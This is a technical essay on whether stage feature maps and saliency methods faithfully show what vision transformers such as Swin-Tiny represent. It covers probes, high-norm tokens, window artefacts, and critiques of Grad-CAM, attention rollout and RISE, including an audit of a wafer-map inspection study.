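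Receptive fields limit what a token can represent. In Swin-Tiny's first stage, the two blocks let a token gather information from at most 14 by 14 patches, or 56 by 56 pixels. A token at that stage therefore cannot represent a dog that fills the photograph, though tokens in later stages can. An untrained copy of the model has the same receptive fields, so comparing it with the trained model separates this effect from learning.

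A linear probe can fit more labellings when its input has more channels. With 96 inputs, it can fit any two-way labelling of 97 images, as long as their vectors are in general position, and with 768 inputs it can fit any two-way labelling of 769. This doesn't guarantee better accuracy on new images, but it makes the comparison between stages uneven. To correct for this in their ResNets, Raghu and colleagues joined neighbouring vectors in the early stages until they were about as long as those in the last stage, then averaged over the grid. This improved the probes very little, so the short vectors were not the main reason for the lower accuracy of early stages.

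The plain vision transformer avoids two of these problems because its grid and vector length never change, so the progression people found in its features can't come from coarser cells or longer vectors. This is the best evidence that depth and training can produce such a progression without the stage design.

| Evidence | Main comparison | Grid and vector length across depth |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (Mahaut and Baroni) | Chance | Constant in the transformers, changing in ConvNeXt |
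| Named features (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*) | Single channels of the same networks | Constant |
| Generated images (Ghiasi and colleagues) | Other architectures | Constant in the plain transformer, changing in Swin |
| Class probes on ResNets (Raghu and colleagues) | Plain transformers | Changing, with vector length matched |
| Boundary and distance probes (Sanghavi) | Untrained copy | Constant |

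Sanghavi's study is the only one in the table that separates the effects of learning from those of architecture, and neither of the properties it examines is the name of an object. *What Makes for Hierarchical Vision Transformer?* (2021) examined the stage design itself. It replaced Swin's window attention with linear layers that mix tokens the same way for every image, and used the resulting models to argue that earlier research had overlooked the importance of the overall layout.

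### What is known about Swin's stages

Swin's last stage clearly holds semantic information, because the model's own linear classifier predicts the class from that stage's output. The evidence for the first three stages comes mostly from other networks, namely ResNet, ConvNeXt and the plain vision transformer. Published probe accuracies for each stage of Swin, Pyramid Vision Transformer or Hiera are hard to find. Semantic information very likely becomes easier to extract somewhere between the first stage and the last, but how much of that gain occurs at each stage remains an open question.

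An experiment with linear probes could settle this for Swin-Tiny. The researcher would save the output of each stage in the trained network and in several untrained copies. Joining eight neighbouring tokens in stage 1, four in stage 2 and two in stage 3 gives 768 numbers everywhere, the same as one token in stage 4. After averaging over the grid, one set of probes would predict edge density and colour balance, and another would predict names from a collection that Swin was not trained on, such as types of food. The gain from training at stage $s$ is

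$$G_s=A_s^{\text{trained}}-A_s^{\text{untrained}}$$

where $A_s$ is the accuracy of the probe on new images. The hierarchy view predicts that $G_s$ for names rises from stage to stage. If the trained and untrained accuracies rise by the same amount, the design is enough to explain the rise.

Stage 3 allows a further check because its six blocks all use a 14 by 14 grid and 384 channels. If names become easier to read from the first block to the sixth, neither patch merging nor longer vectors can be the cause. The researcher should also probe inside the blocks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that choosing both the module and the layer improved accuracy substantially more than choosing only the layer and probing block outputs. A low score for a stage's output could therefore mean that the information was easier to read a step earlier.

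The results for the middle stages matter most for interpreting published figures. If $G_s$ for names stays near zero until stage 4, a row of maps in which a dog seems to emerge gradually can't show meaning building up across stages.

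## Does a position in a late-stage map correspond to the same position in the input?

A bright cell over a dog's head in a late-stage map may not represent the head, even if the map depends on training and the stage holds semantic information. Attention may have mixed information from another part of the photograph into the cell, and some tokens have long vectors for reasons that have little to do with the patch at their position.

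### How far information travels in Swin-Tiny

In Swin-Tiny's first block, a token can receive information only from its own window, a square of 28 by 28 pixels that may not be centred on the token. After this block, two neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of a window border share no input pixels.

The second block shifts the windows by 3 tokens. The grid's columns run from 0 to 55, and the old windows cover columns 0–6, 7–13 and so on, while a new window covers columns 3–9. This window overlaps two old ones, so its tokens can receive information from columns 0–13, which span 56 pixels. At the edges of the image, columns 0–2 and 52–55 form narrower windows that each lie inside one old window, so their tokens can still receive information from a span of only 28 pixels.

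The same calculation works for the later stages, with the window size, shift and merging rule that *Swin Transformer* specifies. The table gives the width of the area in a 224 by 224 pixel image from which a token can receive information.

| After | Width of one cell (pixels) | Largest reach (pixels) | Smallest reach (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, block 1 | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Stage 1, block 2 | 4 | 56 | 28 |
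| Stage 2, block 1 | 8 | 112 | 84 |
| Stage 2, block 2 | 8 | 168 | 84 |
| Stage 3, block 1 | 16 | 196 | 196 |
| Stage 3, block 2 | 16 | 224 | 196 |
| Stage 3, blocks 3–6 | 16 | 224 | 224 |
| Stage 4, both blocks | 32 | 224 | 224 |

Every token can therefore receive information from the whole photograph by the third block of stage 3. In stage 4, one window covers the whole 7 by 7 grid, so information can move from any cell to any other in one attention step.

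These figures are upper limits. Raghu and colleagues tested how much of the potential reach is used in a plain vision transformer by measuring how strongly each input pixel affected the central token. The token's effective reach became global about halfway through the network, but the patch beneath it kept an unusually strong influence because of residual connections. The central patch mattered far less in the attention module's output before the residual connection added the old token back. Swin has the same connections within each stage, and patch merging joins only neighbouring tokens, so some content should stay in place there too.

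### What the last grid contains

Raghu and colleagues also used CKA to compare single tokens from the final block with every input patch. In a model with a class token, tokens from the interior of the grid were most similar to the patches at their own positions, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. The match was much weaker in a transformer that averages its final tokens, as Swin does. In the highest layers of that model, a linear probe on one token classified images about as well as a probe on all the tokens together.

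Ghiasi and colleagues found a sudden change in the last block even in a model with a class token. In earlier blocks, the activation map of a single feature often followed the outline of an object or a surface, such as the gravel around a lizard. In the last block, the maps they describe became fairly uniform. The model's classifier scored 84.2% on ImageNet when given the class token, and still averaged 75.75% when given a single patch token instead. They conclude that the last block gives all tokens roughly the same information, and they say this contradicts Raghu and colleagues. But the accuracy test only detects whether a token contains information about the object's class, and a token can contain that and still resemble its own patch more than any other.

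Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested this correspondence in a pretrained Swin. Swin's class score is an average over the cells of the last grid, so the classifier can also score each cell separately. Karjauv counted a cell as foreground if it touched the box that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around the object, and as background otherwise. Among foreground cells, 75.2% favoured the correct class, but at least one background cell also favoured it in 89.2% of photographs. That share fell to 35.8% when Karjauv covered the object and ran the network again. For the convolutional ResNet-50, it fell from 34.5% to 28.7%.

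The scenery alone therefore accounts for less than half of Swin's background hits. Covering an object also creates a strange new shape, which can disrupt a network's predictions, but ResNet-50's figure fell far less on the same covered photographs. The most likely explanation, which Karjauv also gives, is that attention carried evidence of the object into the background cells. The result shows that a cell of Swin's last grid can indicate "dog" with no part of the dog beneath it. It does not show how much of the background is affected, because one such cell is enough for a photograph to count.

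With everything outside the box covered, 76.0% of the foreground cells favoured the correct class, about as many as before, so they did not depend on the background in the same way.

### High-norm tokens in plain transformers

Norm maps have a further problem, because a token's norm may reflect the token's role in the network's computation. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found two separate groups of tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. Most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

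Linear probes showed that high-norm tokens held different information from normal ones. A probe identified the correct grid position for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm tokens, and the patch's pixels were also harder to reconstruct from high-norm tokens. Yet a probe given a single high-norm token identified the aircraft model 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. On ImageNet, the difference was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%.

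Darcet and colleagues infer that large transformers reuse tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot in the sky would mark a token used for storage rather than anything special in that part of the sky. To prevent this, they added registers, extra learned tokens that the model processes with the patches and discards at the end. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. *DINOv3* reports that high-norm patches reappeared in the background in its largest model and that four registers eliminated them.

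Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, removed the high-norm tokens without retraining. In OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, they found fewer than ten channels inside one MLP that were consistently very active wherever a high-norm token was about to form. They wrote a procedure to find such channels, which they call register neurons, and then intervened on them:

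1. Record each register neuron's highest activation across the grid.
2. Copy that value to a token of the researchers' choice.
3. Set the neuron's activation to zero at all other tokens.

The high norm moved to the chosen token, and the researchers could arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart without changing the photograph. When they moved the high norms into an added blank token, the spots disappeared from the image grid. DINOv2 kept its ImageNet accuracy of 86.3%, and its overlap score on ADE20K rose from 48.2 to 49.1. Switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The network thus depends on having these high-norm tokens, but not on where they are.

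Even with the bright spots removed, the remaining tokens may not describe their own patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measures how often the patch token with the highest cosine similarity to the class token lies inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7% of photographs for a plain transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for a ResNet, where the average of the final grid replaced the class token.

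Shi and colleagues also covered the patches whose tokens were most similar to the class token. Accuracy hardly changed even when they covered more than half of the image, but it fell sharply when they covered the least similar patches. They conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens during training. Cosine similarity is an indirect measure, since two tokens can be similar because of components unrelated to the object. Still, the covering test makes it unlikely that the most similar tokens get their content from the patches at their positions.

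In a smaller transformer, replacing global attention with window attention in every layer raised the share of photographs whose best match was inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Swin's windows may similarly help keep content in place in the early stages.

### Norm maps of Swin and Pyramid Vision Transformer

Baxevanakis and colleagues examined whether hierarchical transformers also have high-norm tokens. They mapped the token norms in the last layer's output for the second versions of Swin and Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). In Swin's maps, the high-norm tokens clustered over coherent parts of the image. In PVT's maps, they were concentrated in small regions, except in the smallest model, PVT-b0, whose maps still resembled the image.

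The researchers tested Swin-S, the second-smallest Swin, and PVT-b2, which has 25.4 million parameters. They collected the norms of all final tokens from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and called the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model outliers. They then trained linear probes to predict a token's position on the grid, reconstruct the pixels of its patch, and classify the whole image from a single token.

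| Measurement | Swin-S, normal | Swin-S, outlier | PVT-b2, normal | PVT-b2, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position: correct predictions | 19.44% | 13.38% | 37.84% | 100% |
| Position: average distance from the true cell | 2.67 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Pixel reconstruction: error | 3,945 | 3,687 | 3,826 | 5,132 |
| Image classification: accuracy | 74.12% | 76.16% | 69.29% | 63.54% |

Neither Swin nor PVT shows the pattern found in plain transformers, where outliers give worse predictions of position and pixels but better classification. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that Swin concentrates details of appearance in its outliers and spreads information about position more evenly, while PVT's outliers preserve coarse position, but the numbers only partly support this.

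Position is hard to read from any of Swin-S's final tokens. Predictions are off by an average of 2.67 cells for normal tokens and 2.59 for outliers, only slightly better than the 3.04 cells from always guessing the centre of the grid. Outliers are slightly closer on average, but predictions from normal tokens are exactly right more often. A poor position score does not mean that attention has moved the content. Swin has no absolute position embedding, a vector that encodes each token's place on the grid, so a token could describe the dog's ear beneath it without containing the ear's coordinates.

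The 6.5% lower reconstruction error for Swin-S's outliers may simply reflect easier patches rather than more information in the tokens. These outliers lay on patches that resembled their neighbours slightly more than other patches did, and such plain patches are easier to reconstruct. In DINOv2, the outliers had higher errors even though they lay on plain patches, which strengthens the evidence that they had lost local information.

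#### A cutoff that always finds outliers

The cutoff selects the longest 2% of tokens in every model, even when they don't form a distinct group. Baxevanakis and colleagues show two groups of norms for all the PVT models except PVT-b0, but they report no such split for Swin. DINOv2-S, a small plain transformer with clean norm maps, gives a baseline for a model without real outliers. Classifying images from its longest tokens was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than from its other tokens. The difference was 2.0 points in Swin-S and 18.3 points in DINOv2-G, the version with the clearest outliers. By this measure, Swin-S's outliers look more like the upper end of an ordinary range than like storage tokens.

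#### Why PVT's outliers score 100% on position

The baseline distance for PVT-b2, 2.65 cells, matches a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. The longest 2% of tokens are then about one token per photograph, since 2% of 49 is 0.98. If the longest token always lies in the same cell, such as a corner, a probe would score 100% with a distance of zero just by learning that such tokens belong there, whatever the photograph showed.

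Baxevanakis and colleagues instead credit PVT's convolutions, which mix each token with its immediate neighbours in every block and so keep content near its place. This helps to explain why normal tokens do fairly well, but not why outliers are perfect. As further evidence, they show that accuracy rises as they narrow the test from the longest half of the tokens to the longest 2%, but the same rise would occur if a few cells had consistently long tokens. PVT's outliers also score lower on classification, which would fit a fixed cell near the border, where the main object seldom is.

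High-norm tokens can favour some positions. In DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found places on the grid where more than 20% of tokens had a high norm, compared with 2.37% overall. These outliers were more common near the border, perhaps because photographers tend to put their subject in the centre. Counting PVT-b2's outliers in each of the 49 cells would show whether they also favour some positions. If nearly all of them fall in one cell, the brightest spot in its norm map is due to the model rather than the photograph.

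The study covers only the last layer of the hierarchical models, so it does not show whether artefacts appear in stages 1 to 3. For a plain transformer, DINOv2-L, the researchers also drew a map after every block. Artefacts appeared early, faded for a few blocks and then returned, so a clean map at the end of one stage of a hierarchical model would not guarantee a clean one at the next.

### Patterns from windows and position embeddings

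A stage map can also show a regular grid caused by the network's attention windows. Hiera adds a learned position embedding to its tokens at the start and uses windows of 8 by 8 tokens in its first stage. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) found that these embeddings repeat every 8 tokens, aligned with the windows. This happens because all windows share the same attention weights. Training adjusts these weights to suit every window at once, which pushes the embeddings of different windows towards the same pattern.

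The repetition was much stronger in models that had learned by filling in missing parts of images. This training deletes most of the windows, so the network cannot rely on any one being present. The paper shows the pattern in the embeddings themselves, which residual connections carry into the first stage's output. A map of that stage could therefore contain a 7 by 7 grid of similar tiles, each 32 pixels wide, for any photograph.

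Enlarging the input makes the problem worse. The usual method stretches the position embeddings over the larger grid while the windows stay 8 tokens wide, so the two no longer line up. When the researchers fine-tuned a large Hiera at 256 pixels, its accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 85.6% at 224. They then built the embedding from two parts, one for the position within a window and one for the position in the image, and accuracy at 256 pixels rose to 86.0%. Enlarging a photograph to get a finer map from the original Hiera may therefore produce features that the misalignment has distorted.

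Resizing also affected DINOv2, where Darcet and colleagues noticed vertical stripes in the positions of high-norm tokens. They traced the stripes to the step that shrinks the position embeddings from a 16 by 16 grid to a 7 by 7 grid during training. Smoothing the embeddings during this step removed the stripes.

Images without content are a simple way to expose such effects. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) describes a method that selects patch tokens, many of them at the left and right edges. The method still favoured those edges when the input was pure white, pure black or random noise, so the preference can't come from objects. The paper attributes it to the way the program flattens the grid into a list, but these inputs don't test that explanation.

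At its usual input size, Swin-Tiny would produce four flat norm maps from a uniform grey image, so we would learn nothing about the model from them. Without an absolute position embedding, every cell gets the same token. Attention then averages identical values, so the attention weights don't affect the result, and patch merging treats every group alike.

In an ordinary photograph, the windows affect the feature map because tokens on either side of a border attend to different neighbours. Any visible seams would most likely lie at the borders of the shifted windows in each stage's last block. For a 224-pixel image, the stage 1 borders are 12, 40, 68 and so on up to 208 pixels from the left or top. The stage 2 borders are at 24, 80, 136 and 192 pixels, the stage 3 borders are at 48 and 160, and stage 4 has none. Lines that remain at these places after averaging the maps of many photographs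 come from the architecture.

### When to trust a location

The architecture of Swin-Tiny lets a stage 1 token receive information from at most ten patches, or 40 pixels, away in each direction along a row or column. A reader can therefore safely link a bright area in a stage 1 map to that neighbourhood, though not to an exact patch. From stage 2 onwards, the limits are too loose to locate the source of a bright area, so that requires a test.

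One test alters part of the input and records which cells change. For the last stage of Swin-Tiny, the researcher divides the photograph into 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, one beneath each cell, and blurs one square at a time. If $x_i$ is the original token in cell $i$ and $x_i^{(j)}$ is the token after blurring square $j$, the relative change and the share that comes from the cell's own square are

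$$D_{ij}=\frac{\lVert x_i-x_i^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert x_i\rVert},\qquad L_i=\frac{D_{ii}}{\sum_{j=1}^{49}D_{ij}}$$

$L_i$ is $1/49$, or about 2%, for a cell that depends equally on all squares, and 1 for a cell that depends only on its own square. The test takes 50 runs of the network per photograph. For a norm map, the researcher should also measure the change in each token's length. Blurring a square avoids the sharp outline that a grey square would add, but it barely alters a plain sky, so a second round should replace each square with one from another photograph.

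In the other test, the researcher pastes a dog onto a plain background, draws the map, moves the dog 32 pixels to the right and draws the map again. If the bright spot represents the dog, it should move by one cell in stage 4 and by two in stage 3. If it stays in place, it reflects its position on the grid. If it jumps to another empty part of the background, it behaves like the storage tokens in DINOv2.

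Even a well-localised map will change slightly, because the window borders now cross the dog in different places. For stage 3, moving the dog by 112 pixels avoids most of this change. That distance is four window widths in stage 1, two in stage 2 and one in stage 3, so the dog keeps its place relative to the borders except near the edges of the image.

A location can be safely read from a norm map if the bright cells depend mainly on their own squares of the input and nearby ones, and if the brightness follows the object when it moves. Both effects should hold across many photographs and be stronger than in untrained copies of the network. If a norm map fails these tests, the stage output may still contain the location in another form. Swin's results on ADE20K indicate that further training on labelled pixels can recover locations from its features even where cell brightness does not show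 them.

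## Do highlighted regions affect the prediction?

A bright cell over a dog's head can have no effect on the prediction "dog", because the calculation of a stage map does not involve a class. Brightness is least connected to the prediction in the norm map of Swin's last stage. The final layer normalisation cancels each token's overall scale, so doubling every number in a token would make its cell twice as bright but leave all class scores unchanged. At the earlier stages, patch merging does preserve the relative lengths of the four tokens it joins.

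Three widely used methods are meant to connect a picture with the prediction. Grad-CAM uses gradients, attention rollout uses attention weights, and RISE uses changes to the image.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each channel by how strongly the class score responds to it. For a grid of $n$ cells, with $x_{ik}$ as the value of channel $k$ in cell $i$ and $s_c$ as the score for class $c$, they compute

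$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_{ik}},\qquad G_i=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k x_{ik}\Big)$$

The gradient $\partial s_c/\partial x_{ik}$ is the rate at which the score changes with $x_{ik}$. Averaging it over the grid gives the channel's weight $\alpha_k$, and $G_i$ is the brightness of cell $i$. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative results to zero because those cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

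In Swin-Tiny, the formula has an exact meaning if the program reads the tokens after the final layer normalisation. The class score is then $b_c+\frac{1}{49}\sum_i w_c\cdot x_i$, so the gradient for channel $k$ is $w_{ck}/49$ in every cell. Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, which leaves

$$G_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{w_c\cdot x_i}{49}\Big)$$

A cell's brightness is therefore its positive contribution to the class score. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) prove more generally that Grad-CAM gives the same map as its predecessor CAM and their own method, HiResCAM, apart from a constant factor, for convolutional networks that end in averaging and one linear layer.

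The result applies to cells, and attention may have brought a cell's evidence from elsewhere in the photograph. It also fails at earlier stages, where the tokens still have to pass through more attention, MLPs and normalisation. The gradient there differs from cell to cell, so the average can mislead. Suppose one channel has the value 2 in one cell and 4 in another, and the class score is three times the first value and doesn't depend on the second. The gradients are 3 and 0, with an average of 1.5, so Grad-CAM gives the cells 3 and 6, and the cell that has no effect on the score appears twice as bright as the other.

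HiResCAM avoids this error by multiplying each value by its own gradient, which gives 6 and 0. But the proof that it shows only what the network used covers the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one linear layer. In Swin, it also has a trap. Write $u_i$ for a token of the last stage before the final normalisation. Scaling $u_i$ up or down does not affect the score, so the score's rate of change in the direction of $u_i$ is zero:

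$$\sum_k u_{ik}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial u_{ik}}=0$$

The left side is the HiResCAM value of the cell. HiResCAM therefore gives zero everywhere if it is applied one step too early, apart from tiny remainders that min-max rescaling would turn into a picture. Grad-CAM does not give zero at that step because it averages gradients over the whole grid, but it makes cells with longer token vectors brighter even though vector length has no effect on the score.

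Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at telling classes apart as they moved from deep to shallow layers of a ResNet. If a figure shows a Grad-CAM map for each Swin stage and only the last map singles out a dog, the earlier maps may look vague because Grad-CAM works poorly at those stages.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network in which they knew that one region had no effect on the prediction. They started from VGG16, a convolutional network that feeds its last grid into dense layers with a separate weight for every cell. In their version, the grid had 14 rows, and they held the weights for the bottom nine at zero throughout training.

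Convolutions still carry some information from the pixels under those rows into the rows that the network uses. The researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. They call this region the dead zone. The masked network's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% without the mask.

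They tested it on 200 images that each show two animals of the same kind, one of them in the dead zone. They made half of the images by joining two photographs and half with an image generator. For each map, they divided the L2 norm of the values in the dead zone by the L2 norm of the whole map. A uniformly bright map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%, and a correct map would score 0%.

| Method | How it weights the channels | Joined photographs | Generated images |
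|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | By the gradient in each cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ScoreCAM | By the score when only the region where the channel is active stays visible | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | By the fall in the score when the channel is removed | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | By the average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Opti-CAM | By a search for weights that keep the score high | 32.7% | 32.0% |
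| EigenCAM | By the leading component of the activations | 51.7% | 55.8% |

All the methods except HiResCAM apply one weight per channel to the whole grid, so a channel that matters in the upper half also brightens the map wherever it is active in the lower half. EigenCAM is the closest to a stage map because it doesn't use a class. It did no better than a uniformly bright picture would.

The researchers also prove a theorem about Grad-CAM in a simple random network, with one convolutional layer, max pooling and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. The averaged weights $\alpha_k$ are random numbers centred on zero. At any cell, their weighted sum of activations is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. Cutting off the negative half leaves a positive average:

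$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,Z)\big]=\frac{\sigma_Z}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum at a given cell and $\sigma_Z$ is its standard deviation, which grows with the size of the activations. So on average over random networks, Grad-CAM highlights any patch that isn't black, including patches the network ignores. The theorem applies only before training, which is why the experiment with the trained network matters.

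HiResCAM's perfect score doesn't account for the opposite error, which is leaving regions blank that the network can see. Its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% was invisible to the network. The classifier gave the blank cells no weight, but some of the pixels beneath them influenced cells higher up.

The failure cannot occur in the same form in Swin's final, normalised grid, because the classifier applies the same weights to all 49 cells, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients adds no error. It can occur at stages 1 to 3, where gradients differ between cells. No one seems to have published this experiment for Swin, and the rates in the table are weak evidence of how large the error would be there. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so a method can pass that test and still make this error.

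### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced for language models, estimates how much of each input token reaches a later token. It averages the attention matrix $A_l$ of each layer $l$ over the heads, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

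$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

If a token gives 20% of its attention to a neighbour, the formula attributes 10% of the token's new content to that neighbour and at least half to the token itself. In a plain vision transformer, the class token's row of $R$ has one number per patch, and the program arranges these numbers as a map.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a larger model for judging sentiment, they used input gradients for the comparison, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

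Attention rollout maps call for caution because the method rests on many simplifying assumptions. It ignores the MLPs and the content of the values that attention moves, and it assumes that every residual connection carries exactly half of the signal. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing how information propagates through attention, not how the tokens themselves change. For a given image, rollout also produces the same map whether the class being explained is "dog" or "cat".

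Swin has no class token, so $R$ has no obvious row to read. Swin computes a separate 49 by 49 attention matrix for each window. A program could place these in one matrix for the whole grid, with zeros between tokens in different windows. But patch merging reduces the first stage's 3,136 tokens to 784, so the matrices before and after a merge differ in size and cannot be multiplied without a rule for combining the merged rows.

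### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treat the network as a black box. Their method needs only its inputs and outputs, so it works for Swin without any change:

1. Make a small grid of random zeros and ones.
2. Enlarge it smoothly to more than the size of the image and crop it at a random position, which gives a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that some regions go dark, and record the probability of the class.
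4. Repeat this with thousands of masks.
5. For each pixel, average the probabilities, weighted by how visible the pixel was.

With $N$ masks $M_j$, an average mask value of $\bar M$, and $f_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the importance of pixel $p$ is

$$S(p)=\frac{1}{N\bar M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_c(x\odot M_j)\,M_j(p)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the image $x$ and the mask pixel by pixel. In a photograph of several sheep, a ResNet had also predicted "cow". The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

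RISE is itself an intervention, because it masks parts of the input and measures the model's response. It tests the effect of darkening regions in combination. Altering them in another way might affect the prediction differently.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two tests for ranking maps by their effect on the prediction. The deletion test removes pixels from an image in the order of the map, brightest first, and records the probability $P_c(f)$ of the class after a fraction $f$ has gone. The score is the average over the whole process:

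$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 P_c(f)\,df$$

The deletion score is 0.5 if the probability falls from 1 to 0 in a straight line, and 0.1 if it stays at 1 until a tenth of the pixels have been removed and then drops to 0. A lower score is better. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. Neither test compares the map with a human-drawn outline of the object. A network may recognise a car by the road beneath it, in which case a map that highlights the road is correct.

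Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something else, so a deletion score measures how the network responds to that particular replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For the insertion test, they started from a blurred image because sharp shapes on a plain canvas can mislead a classifier, for example when an oval region looks like a balloon.

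According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours maps that sharply pick out a few important regions, while the insertion test favours maps that also cover secondary evidence. In its comparisons, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because that test starts from the real image, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black image, unlike anything the network normally receives.

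### An audit of Swin on wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applied these tests to Swin-Tiny and three other networks. The networks sorted wafer maps, which show the working and faulty chips on a round silicon disc, into nine classes, eight for patterns of faults and one for no pattern. The researchers trained each network three times from random weights on images of 64 by 64 pixels and tested the heatmaps on 198 images per run. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM for Swin and two convolutional networks, and with rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small plain vision transformer.

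When deleted regions were filled with zero, the value for the empty background of a wafer map, Swin with Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.432 over the three runs and ViT with rollout had 0.211. Jia and colleagues also tried other rankings and another fill on one run of each network. The next table gives the deletion scores for those runs.

| Network and its usual map | Usual map, zero fill | Random order, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Usual map, blur fill |
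|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Swin's Grad-CAM maps were barely better than a random order on deletion and slightly worse on insertion (0.448 against 0.453). The RISE score of 0.096 shows that Swin did have a small set of important pixels to find.

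#### Four numbers for a whole image

The small grid probably causes much of the problem. On a 64 by 64 pixel image, Swin's last stage has only 2 by 2 cells, so Grad-CAM produces one number for each quarter of the wafer. That is too coarse to pick out a scratch, and the ranking of pixels within each quarter depends on how the map is enlarged. If the enlargement is bilinear, the brightest pixels lie in a corner of the image, which is mostly empty background because the wafer is round. This would explain why deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered Swin's confidence by only 0.034, compared with 0.362 for ViT with rollout.

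Rollout on ViT-Tiny used a 16 by 16 grid. To test whether the fineness of the grid explains rollout's advantage, Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the same ViT. It scored 0.492, no better than chance, and they conclude that the method matters, not just the grid. But this control is weak, because they describe the target as the last transformer layer, and a ViT's classifier receives only the class token from that layer. The patch tokens it outputs don't affect the prediction, so a Grad-CAM map drawn from them would be meaningless on any grid. The class token's attention in the last layer alone is a better comparison. It scored 0.367, so combining all twelve layers by rollout clearly helped.

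The audit also does not test the exact result for Swin, because Jia and colleagues computed Grad-CAM from the output of the last stage, which in common implementations comes before the final normalisation.

#### Other fills and other images

When the researchers blurred the selected pixels instead of setting them to zero, ResNet18 had the best score and ViT's large advantage over Swin disappeared. They suggest that the network can still recognise the pattern after a compact group of faulty chips is blurred, which penalises a map that has found exactly those chips. Their random baseline covers only the zero fill, so it is unclear whether Swin's 0.700 with blurring is better than chance.

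RISE may also do well on the deletion test partly because of how the test fills deleted pixels. RISE's masks darken pixels towards zero, and the test sets them to zero, so RISE has already measured much the same kind of change. This is a legitimate way to predict the effect of blanking a region, but the result is weaker evidence that RISE would predict the effect of other changes.

On a second set of images, the order of the two methods was reversed. MVTec AD consists of photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts, and networks pretrained on ImageNet classified each product as defective or not. For Swin, Grad-CAM scored 0.509 on deletion and RISE scored 0.709. For ViT, RISE had the lower score, 0.656 compared with 0.770 for rollout. Jia and colleagues take this as support for their view that Grad-CAM suits Swin because Swin keeps a spatial grid, as convolutional networks do. They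 call the study exploratory because they trained each network only once.

Another explanation is that blanking out parts of a product makes it look defective. DenseNet121 still gave "defective" an average probability of 0.938 as pixels were removed in the order given by RISE. If a network classifies almost every masked image as defective, RISE has little variation to use in estimating which pixels matter. The result would then reflect an unsuitable fill more than it reflects Swin and Grad-CAM. Finer masks did not help Swin, whose RISE scores were 0.855 with a 16 by 16 grid and 0.795 with a 32 by 32 grid.

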